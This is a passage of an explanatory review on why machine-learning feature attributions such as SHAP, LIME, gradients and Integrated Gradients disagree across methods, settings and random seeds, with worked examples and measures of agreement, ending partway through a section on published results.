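# Instability of Feature Attributions Across Methods and Settings, and Its Effect on Scientific Conclusions

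## What is a feature attribution, and in what ways can it be unstable?

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a score for how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. Banks, hospitals and research groups use these scores to explain models that are too complex to read directly. The scores depend on the model, the procedure that computes them, the options the user picks and often random numbers, so two attributions of the same prediction can conflict.

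In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a neural network that rejects a loan applicant called Alice with high confidence. The network was trained on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. They ran SHAP, a widely used attribution method, twice on the same network and the same application. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings status, checking account status and credit history in the other. Alice could reasonably read the first list as advice to ask for a smaller loan and the second as advice to save more. This case is extreme, since the leading feature kept first place in about 96 to 97% of runs on this dataset.

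The network in this example is the model, a function fitted to past data that takes in a row of values and returns a number, here the probability that an applicant is a bad risk. That number is the prediction. A feature is one of the values that go in: a column such as loan duration in a table, a pixel in an image, a word in a text, a letter at one position in a stretch of DNA. For a model $f$ with $d$ features and an input $x$, the attribution is the vector

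$$\phi(f, x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Many methods give the scores a sign. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method LIME, they illustrated it with a model that predicts flu: sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Few readers study the whole vector. Most look at the top-k features, the k features with the largest scores in absolute value, and membership of that short list can change when the scores themselves barely move.

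A local attribution scores the features for a single prediction, while a global attribution scores them for the model as a whole. Analysts often build a global attribution by averaging the absolute local scores over many inputs. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) instead defines a feature's global importance by the predictive power it adds. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters across the dataset may be irrelevant to a particular prediction, and vice versa. Averaging over inputs cancels some of the random error in local scores, but it does not remove a difference between methods that goes in the same direction for every input.

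### The main families of methods

Several methods start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked the pixels of an image by the size of this rate, so the top pixels are those where a tiny change would most affect a class's score. A saliency map shows the result as a picture.

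Gradient times Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. A feature whose value is zero always scores zero. If black is encoded as zero, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background, an example from *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017).

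Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient for a single pixel can differ greatly between two images that look identical to a person. To address this, their method, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients. The user chooses the strength of the noise and the number of copies.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients. The method needs a baseline, which is a reference input that represents the absence of features, such as an all-black image. It averages the model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline.

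Occlusion hides part of the input instead of using gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

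LIME also alters the input, but it creates many variants, each with a random selection of words or image patches removed. It records the model's output for each variant and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP scores each of Alice's features by how far the expected prediction moves when that feature is revealed. The size of the move depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Common versions fill in the features not yet revealed from background data, a sample of rows from the training set. Each extra feature doubles the number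 of combinations to evaluate. The 16 features of the German Credit data make 65,536 combinations, so the general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate the scores from a sample of them.

Class activation maps apply to image networks with convolutional layers, which scan an image for patterns and record where each pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the pattern maps from the last such layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The resulting heat map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for some well-known networks. The older CAM method works only for networks of one design.

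### Four sources of variation

With the data held fixed, an attribution can still change for four reasons.

| What varies | What stays the same | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Model, application | The bank uses LIME instead of SHAP |
| A setting of the method | Model, application, method | The bank takes its background data from approved applicants only, instead of from all past applicants |
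| The random seed of the explanation | Model, application, method, settings | The software draws a different 100 rows from the same pool of past applicants |
| The trained model | Data, application, method, settings | The bank trains the network again and gets a new one with the same accuracy |

Alice's two lists come from running the same method twice with the same settings on the same network, so they belong in the random seed row.

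Settings and seeds are easy to confuse because both are specified in the same software call. Some settings change a method's target quantity, which is the exact number it would return with unlimited computation. A new seed changes only the error of the estimate, and a larger sample shrinks that error. Some settings also affect only the error. In SmoothGrad, for example, the number of noisy copies affects only how precisely the software estimates the average gradient. The noise level, however, determines which average is estimated, so more computation will not make the results for two noise levels converge. The baseline of Integrated Gradients also changes the target. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Grad-CAM have no random step, so the seed of the explanation does not affect their results.

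Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) classify instability slightly differently in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They use "disagreement problem" for differences between methods on one model, "solution diversity" for differences between models under one method, and "numerical stability" for sampling noise and the settings that control it. The Rashomon effect is the fact that many models can fit the same data equally well by different strategies. To study it, they trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets, varying only the random starting weights.

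When retraining a network changes its attributions, the old and new attributions can both be correct for their own networks, because two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different features. This explanation doesn't apply when the model stays the same and only the attribution method's random seed changes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) accordingly treats the choice of method for a given model and the stability of explanations across equivalent models as separate questions. A scientist who trains one network and publishes one feature ranking has to answer both.

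Sensitivity to changes in the input is a separate kind of instability. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) use "robustness" only for how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. They also warn that papers use "robustness", "stability" and even "fidelity" for the same property, so a claim that a method is "stable" means little unless the reader knows what was varied.

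### Instability and unfaithfulness

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually computes. One way to measure it is to perturb the input and compare the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) credits this measure to Yeh and colleagues. It doesn't involve running the method twice, and an attribution can do well on stability and badly on faithfulness, or the reverse.

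Sundararajan and colleagues describe a one-input network that shows how a stable attribution can be wrong. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero on every run, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, even though it alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Zero is the correct slope at that point, but it is a poor measure of how much the input contributed.

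The same kind of failure can occur in scientific work. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated DNA sequences 200 letters long and trained a network to classify them as positive if they contained both GATA and CAGATG, and negative if they contained only one. In the sequence they plot, Gradient times Input misses GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity at a reference input, finds both patterns. Rerunning Gradient times Input on that network would not reveal the omission, because the method would give the same result each time.

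SHAP with a random background sample can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the target scores for savings and loan duration are 0.051 and 0.049, and each run's estimates are off by up to 0.005, too high as often as too low. Savings will rank higher in some runs and loan duration in others. Any single ranking is unreliable, but the average over many runs converges to the target scores and so gives the correct order. The errors do cancel in expectation if the model has few enough features for the software to go through every combination of them, because each row of the training data is equally likely to enter the sample.

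A score is "right" here if it matches the target quantity, though the analyst's chosen target may not suit the question. More repeatable scores are also not always closer to the target. Hwang and colleagues found that using cluster centres as the background gave more repeatable scores than using random rows, but on a large credit dataset the cluster-centre scores were further from those computed with the full training data. This may be partly because cluster centres define a different target.

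### What scientists do with the ranking

A bank uses an attribution to explain a decision, but researchers more often use one as a lead about the world outside the model. Biologists train a model to recognise a disease from the activity of thousands of genes and take the highest-scoring genes as candidate biomarkers, which are measurable signs of the disease. Climate scientists can train a network to forecast rainfall from maps of sea temperature and treat the highest-scoring stretches of ocean as possible drivers of the rainfall. Chemists score the atoms of a molecule to find the part that makes it active, and Sundararajan and colleagues included a chemistry model among the first applications of Integrated Gradients.

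All of these uses require two inferences, first from the score to what the model relies on, and then from the model to how nature works. Unstable scores undermine the first inference, and the second is unreliable even when the scores are stable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that most methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and that a causal reading needs assumptions that authors rarely state.

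Instability affects scientific conclusions mainly through the ranking of features, because follow-up experiments cost money. A laboratory that can afford to test ten genes will test the top ten, so a gene that slips from ninth place to eleventh because of a seed or a software default won't be tested. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports that the genes an analysis puts forward can depend on which model settings the researchers searched over, even when accuracy is the same. Subhash and colleagues, using the example of a scientist who studies protein interactions, argue that false leads may be more tolerable than missed features in such work, since domain knowledge can weed them out. Researchers are unlikely to return to a feature that wrongly drops off the list, so they may miss a discovery.

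## Why do methods applied to the same model give different answers?

Two attribution methods can give conflicting scores for the same prediction, even without bugs or sampling error, because each method estimates a different quantity. The differences are visible in their formulas.

### Five formulas and one prediction

For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the gradient score of feature $i$ is

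$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and the Gradient times Input score is

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the formula for Integrated Gradients, $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

For occlusion, with $x_{-i}$ for all the features other than $i$, the score is the drop in the output:

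$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x'_i, x_{-i})$$

The Shapley value needs one more ingredient, a value function $v(S)$, which says what the model outputs on the strength of the features in the set $S$ alone. The simplest choice gives every feature outside $S$ its baseline value, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, the score is

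$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

All five methods can be applied to the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$ at the point (3, 1), where the output is 3. The slopes are $x_2^2 = 1$ and $2 x_1 x_2 = 6$, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 3 and 6. For Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are $(3\alpha, \alpha)$, with $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The score of $x_1$ is the integral of $3\alpha^2$, which is 1, and the score of $x_2$ is the integral of $6\alpha^2$, which is 2.

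The Shapley calculation uses the function's output at four points: zero at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 1), and 3 at (3, 1). The output rises from zero to 3 only when the second feature in the ordering is added, so that feature gets the full 3. Each feature comes second in half the orderings, so each scores 1.5. Occlusion gives both features a score of 3, since setting either one to zero reduces the output from 3 to zero.

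| Method | Scores with baseline (0, 0) | Scores with baseline (0, −1) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 6) | no baseline to set | Output change per unit, for a tiny change |
| Gradient times Input | (3, 6) | no baseline to set | Output change on the way to zero, if the slope stayed constant |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | Share of the output change when all features move together |
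| Shapley value | (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 0) | Share of the output change when features switch one at a time |
| Occlusion | (3, 3) | (3, 0) | Output lost when one feature alone goes back to its baseline |

Every entry is exact. The function outputs zero at both baselines, so the amount to explain is 3 in both columns. Integrated Gradients scores and Shapley values always add up to that amount, but in the first column the occlusion scores add up to 6 and the Gradient times Input scores to 9.

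### Sharing out an interaction

With the baseline at (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, so the whole output of 3 is an interaction effect, which arises only when several features act together. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, proved that fourteen methods all compute weighted sums of interaction effects and independent effects, which come from one feature alone. The methods differ in how much of each effect they assign to each feature.

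One example is a model that recognises a study room. A book adds 3 to the model's score, and a desk, a lamp and a book together add another 2. With all three present, the Shapley value gives the book its own 3 plus a third of the 2, or about 3.67. Occlusion gives the book 5, because taking the book away removes both the 3 and the 2. It also gives the desk and the lamp 2 each, so it counts the interaction between the three objects three times.

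Integrated Gradients divides an interaction term among its features in proportion to their exponents. For $x_1 x_2^2$, it attributes one third of the output to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$. The Shapley value splits the same term evenly, regardless of the exponents.

These rules also explain the odd behaviour in the table when the baseline moves. Write $u = x_2 + 1$ for the distance of $x_2$ from its new baseline value of −1. The function becomes

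$$x_1 x_2^2 = x_1 - 2 x_1 u + x_1 u^2$$

At the input, $x_1 = 3$ and $u = 2$, so the three terms are 3, −12 and 12. The Shapley value splits both interaction terms evenly between the features, so each feature gets −6 and 6, which cancel. This leaves $x_1$ with a score of 3 and $x_2$ with 0. Integrated Gradients also splits the −12 evenly, but it gives 4 of the 12 to $x_1$ and 8 to $x_2$. The scores are therefore 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 for $x_1$ and −6 + 8 = 2 for $x_2$, the same as before.

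Sundararajan and Najmi picture a box with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. The Shapley value averages over paths along the edges, where each feature changes from its baseline value to its actual value in a single jump. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. If an analyst divides each feature's jump into many small steps and treats every step as a separate player, the Shapley scores converge to those of Integrated Gradients. In the example, a single jump of $x_2$ from −1 to 1 leaves $x_2^2$ unchanged, so $x_2$ gets no credit, but the diagonal passes through the values in between, where $x_2$ does affect the output.

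Formal requirements do not determine whether Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley is right. Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful allocation, such as giving each interaction entirely to the features involved in it, and both methods satisfy all three. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each method is the only one to satisfy a certain list of axioms, but the lists differ in one axiom, so choosing between those two axioms amounts to choosing the method. The one for Baseline Shapley is that a feature's score never falls when the feature's value rises, provided the model's output increases with that feature. The one for Integrated Gradients is that scores are proportional to the feature values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of those values. For the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients therefore gives 180 and 36, the same five-to-one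 ratio as the feature values, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, arrange many methods on a scale by how much of the interactions between features they count. The pure effect, at one end, is the change a feature makes when every other feature is absent. The full effect, at the other end, is the change it makes when all the others are present, which is what occlusion measures. The Shapley value lies between them. For $x_1 x_2^2$ with baseline (0, 0), at an input where the function equals 3, each feature scores 0 under the pure effect, 1.5 under the Shapley value and 3 under the full effect.

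### What stands in for an absent feature

A single baseline is only one way to represent absence. SHAP usually averages over many possible values of the missing features, and there are two main ways to choose them. The marginal value function draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \big]$$

The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the known features:

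$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \big]$$

Much of the literature calls the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the two give the same result when the features are independent. Real features are rarely independent, so the choice between the versions usually matters, even for the simplest model.

Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$, and both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. We want to explain the prediction at (1, 1). Under both marginal and conditional filling, the expected output is 0 when no features are known and 1 when $x_1$ or both features are known. The two versions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Under marginal filling, knowing $x_2$ leaves the expected output at 0, so the scores are (1, 0). Under conditional filling, knowing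 that $x_2$ is 1 makes a high $x_1$ more likely and raises the expected output to 0.8. $x_1$ then adds 1 to the expected output if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second. Its score is the average of these, 0.6, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 0.4 even though the model ignores it.

Sundararajan and Najmi regard such credit as a defect. They fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients, and the fitting dropped seven of the ten features. The conditional version still gave the dropped features nonzero scores. In a fairness audit, this could make a model appear to rely on a protected characteristic that it ignores.

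Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reach the same conclusion with a causal argument. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, a researcher should set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally would. This breaks the link between that input and the others, so the missing features should be drawn from their ordinary, or marginal, distribution. The argument requires no assumptions about what causes what outside the model. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones as a shortcut. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectations were the right target, and that researchers who built better approximations of the conditional ones were improving the wrong quantity.

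Marginal filling has its own drawback, because it gives the model combinations of values that hardly ever occur. In the example, it will sometimes combine $x_1 = 1$ with $x_2 = -2$. Given $x_1 = 1$, $x_2$ has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four standard deviations below the mean. This is harmless for a model that ignores $x_2$, but a neural network has not been trained on such inputs, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

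Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the question. They describe marginal scores as "true to the model" and suited to questions about the model itself, and conditional scores as "true to the data" and suited to questions about the world that produced the data. They support each claim with an experiment.

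The first experiment uses loans from the lending site LendingClub and a logistic regression that predicts default. Each applicant's features were ranked by one version of the Shapley value and set to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This outcome was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly the change that the test produces. The experiment illustrates what the marginal score means more than it shows that applicants are better off with it, since a real applicant who changes one feature may also change others.

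The other experiment is closer to how scientists use attributions. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 true genes than marginal scores did, because they gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. But when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal scores also spread the credit. Changing the model can therefore have some of the same effect as changing the attribution method.

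Conditional scores are also much harder to compute. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that they depend on conditional expectations that the analyst has to model separately. If the analyst instead uses the raw data, and every value in a row is unique in the dataset, fixing any one feature leaves only that row. Sundararajan and Najmi show that all features then receive the same score, whatever the model does. Two analysts who both use conditional scores can still get different results if they smooth the data differently.

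*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another value function, which represents what would happen if someone intervened on the features in the real world. For the model $f = x_1$, the scores depend on why $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated. If $x_1$ drives $x_2$, or a common cause drives both, changing $x_2$ does not affect $x_1$, and the scores are (1, 0). If $x_2$ drives $x_1$, they are (0.6, 0.4). Scientists must already know the direction of influence to use this version, so they cannot learn the direction from the scores. Researchers have not settled on any of these options, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

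### Eight methods as local approximations

The Shapley literature puts the disagreement down to the meaning of absence. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give an account that also covers gradients. They prove that eight popular methods all do the same job, which is to replace the model near the input with a linear function $g$. The methods differ in the set of nearby inputs on which $g$ should match the model, called the neighbourhood, and in the way they measure a mismatch, called the loss. Formally, each method finds

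$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a random disturbance of the input $x$, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from and $\ell$ is the loss. The coefficients of $g^*$ are the attribution scores.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small cloud of points around the input | Slopes |
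| SmoothGrad | Cloud of points around the input | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a LIME variant for continuous data | Cloud of points around the input | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Line from zero to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient times Input | Last stretch of that line, next to the input | Slopes |
| LIME | Copies with random features removed, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP estimator | Copies with random features removed, weighted by the Shapley formula | Outputs |
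| Occlusion | Copies masked one feature at a time | Outputs |

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the best linear function. The example $x_1 x_2^2$ at (3, 1) shows the trade-off. If $x_2$ rises from 1 to 1.01, the output rises by 0.0603. The gradient score of 6 predicts a rise of 0.06, while the occlusion score of 3, read as a slope, predicts 0.03. If $x_2$ drops to 0, the output falls by 3, which occlusion predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 6.

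Han and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of countries. They changed the features that each method had ranked lowest, because a good method's lowest-ranked features should hardly affect the output. The methods that did best were those that most closely resembled the test. These were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input when the test set features to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad when it added random noise.

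The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees only that some bad neighbourhood exists, which may be one that no user cares about, and it does not apply when the model is itself linear. The framework also does not cover Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT.

Methods disagree even about linear models. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 5), the gradient gives the coefficients, (2, 1). Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value, all with a zero baseline, give the coefficients times the inputs, (2, 5), which reverses the ranking. Han and colleagues treat recovery of the coefficients as a basic check, so they recommend gradient-type methods for continuous data. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, instead hold that ideal scores for a linear model are proportional to coefficient times value, a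 standard that plain gradients fail. Both standards are reasonable, because the coefficient measures how strongly the model responds to a feature and the product measures how much the feature adds to this particular prediction.

Koenen and Wright attribute most of the disagreement among the other methods to their baselines. In one of their simulations, a feature has a coefficient of 1 and an average value of 2. When the feature has its average value, a method with a zero baseline gives it a score of 2, and a method that uses the average as its baseline gives it 0. Both scores are correct, since the feature contributes 2 to the output and nothing to the difference from an average case. Across cases, the two methods' scores differ only by a constant, so Koenen and Wright measured agreement by correlation, which ignores such shifts. When they standardised the inputs so that zero was also the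 average, most methods other than plain gradients correlated well with the true effects, although methods with a fixed zero baseline did worse when the effects were nonlinear.

Their simulations contained no interactions or correlated features, however, so neither of the two causes in the examples above could appear. For $x_1 x_2^2$, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value disagree even when they use the same baseline. The finding that baselines cause most disagreement holds for models that add up separate effects, but there is little reason to extend it to a deep network trained on thousands of correlated genes.

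### Can a disagreement reveal something about the model?

If two methods measure different quantities, a conflict between their scores may not be evidence about the model. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution, and that it otherwise reflects the analyst's choices. They would expect plain gradients and KernelSHAP to conflict because the two methods measure different quantities.

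This is a sound warning against careless comparisons, but it excludes too much as a strict rule. Two methods that share all of those choices will usually estimate the same quantity, and any remaining difference is then estimation error, which isn't evidence about the model either.

Differences between targets can be informative. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that when two methods fill in absent features the same way but treat interactions differently, the gap between their scores is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. When they treat interactions the same way but one uses marginal and the other conditional filling, the gap comes entirely from dependence among the features. The paper uses these results to find regions of the data where the explanations agree.

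In the first example, with baseline (0, 0), occlusion gives each feature 3 and the Shapley value gives each 1.5. For a model without interactions, such as $x_1 + x_2^2$, occlusion, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients would all give (3, 1). The gap between 3 and 1.5 therefore proves that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. However, the methods can also agree when features interact. With baseline (0, −1), occlusion and the Shapley value both give (3, 0) because the interaction terms cancel at that point.

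This inference works because the two methods differ in one known respect. The gradient, (1, 6), and the Shapley value, (1.5, 1.5), differ in neighbourhood, units and treatment of interactions, so nobody can tell from the gap between them which of these caused it. Sarpong and Commey are right about comparisons like this, which are the ones users make when they run two popular packages with default settings.

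Their position also explains little about how people use the scores. Few readers of an attribution have a value function in mind. They usually see a ranked list, as Hwang and colleagues note, and the list doesn't show which formula produced it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that even Shapley scores, despite their axioms, do not match what people expect from an explanation of importance.

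Methods also measure "importance" in different units. A gradient is the change in output per unit of a feature, so the feature's rank depends on the unit used. The gradient for a loan's duration is twelve times larger in years than in months, which can move duration up the ranking even though the model's predictions are the same. Gradient times Input is unaffected by that change of unit, but it does change when the zero point moves, as in a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

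For the single prediction $f(3, 1) = 3$, the gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients all rank $x_2$ as the most important feature. The Shapley value and occlusion give a tie with one baseline and rank $x_1$ first with the other. Saying that all of these scores are correct does not help a researcher decide which feature to study next.

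## How is disagreement between methods measured, and how large is it?

A toy function can show that methods conflict, but finding out how often they conflict on real data requires a measure of how far apart two attributions are. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) started by asking 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement.

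Twenty-one of the 25 relied most on the set of top features, usually the first five to ten. The sign of a score mattered to 19, the order of the top features to 18, and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score, to 16. Twenty-four said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of a prediction.

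### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, on all of which a lower value means more disagreement. Four of them look only at the top-k features. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the top-k sets of two attributions, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same rank in both lists. Sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement only those with the same rank and the same sign. Each count is again divided by $k$.

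The remaining two measures compare the order of $m$ features that the user selects, which can be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i D_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all feature pairs that both attributions put in the same order.

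Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision, with seven features ranked by the size of their scores and the signs in brackets:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | credit amount (+) | credit amount (+) |
| 2 | savings (−) | loan duration (+) |
| 3 | loan duration (+) | savings (−) |
| 4 | age (−) | age (+) |
| 5 | housing (+) | existing loans (+) |
| 6 | existing loans (+) | housing (+) |
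| 7 | job (−) | job (−) |

With $k = 5$, the two top-five lists share four features, so feature agreement is 0.8. Credit amount and age have the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.4. Credit amount, savings and loan duration have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 0.6. Only credit amount has both the same rank and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.2. Over all seven features, four features move by one place each, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/336, or 0.93. Of the 21 feature pairs, 19 are in the same order, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.90. The reported agreement between these two lists could therefore range from 0.2 to 0.93, depending on which measure an author chooses.

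Rank agreement is especially strict because it gives no credit for savings and loan duration, which each differ by one place between the two lists. The journal version, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), adds a weighted form that subtracts only $1/k$ from a shared feature's credit for each place it moves, and the two lists score 0.72 on it. Many other authors use the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of different features across the two lists. Here it is 4/6, or 0.67. Hwang and colleagues also use rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the shortest lists the most weight.

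### Chance levels

When two methods' top five features out of seven are compared, random rankings would have an expected feature agreement of 0.71, because each of method A's top five has a 5 in 7 chance of being in a random top five. An agreement of 0.8 is therefore close to chance. Feature agreement in this setting can't fall below 0.6, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. In general, the chance level of feature agreement is $k/d$ for $d$ features, while that of rank agreement is $1/d$, whatever the value of $k$.

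Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, correct for chance with a formula that statisticians have long used to compare clusterings. If $s$ is the score and $\pi$ its chance level, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They apply it to the overlap between attributions and known DNA patterns, but it works in the same way for the overlap between two methods. The table gives the result for the loan example, with plus and minus signs equally likely by chance.

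| Measure | Score | Chance level | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Rank agreement | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Sign agreement | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Rank correlation | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Feature agreement was twice as high as rank agreement, but both were equally far above chance. The rank correlation was still much higher than the top-k scores because small differences in rank lower it only slightly and because it also includes the two features at the bottom of the lists.

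Chance levels can also be very low. Han and Kim calculate that two random sets of 20 positions out of 512 have an expected Jaccard index of 0.020, and they criticise readers who treat 0.5 as a natural midpoint. An index of 0.2 would be ten times the chance level in their example but impossible in the loan example.

These calculations treat every ranking as equally likely, but most uninformative attributions don't behave that way. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, points out that even a map with no information about the particular image has a spatial structure inherited from the grid the network works on. Two such maps could overlap by more than $k/d$ even if neither is right. Position has a similar effect in DNA. For the protein CTCF, Han and Kim put the chance overlap with the binding pattern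 at 0.039 if the pattern can be anywhere in the window, and at 0.070 if it tends to be near the centre, as it does in their data. It is therefore better to estimate the chance level by running random maps through the same software, much as Hwang and colleagues use random reference models to judge reruns of SHAP.

### Results for tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. These six methods make 15 pairs. Two of the four datasets are tabular. COMPAS has seven features on 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a commercial algorithm rated as likely or unlikely to reoffend, and German Credit has 20 features in this study. The other two are AG News, which contains news sentences sorted by topic, and ImageNet, on which the image network was trained. The number of models is eight in the preprint's conclusion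 and six in the journal version: logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees, a feed-forward network, a text network and an image network.

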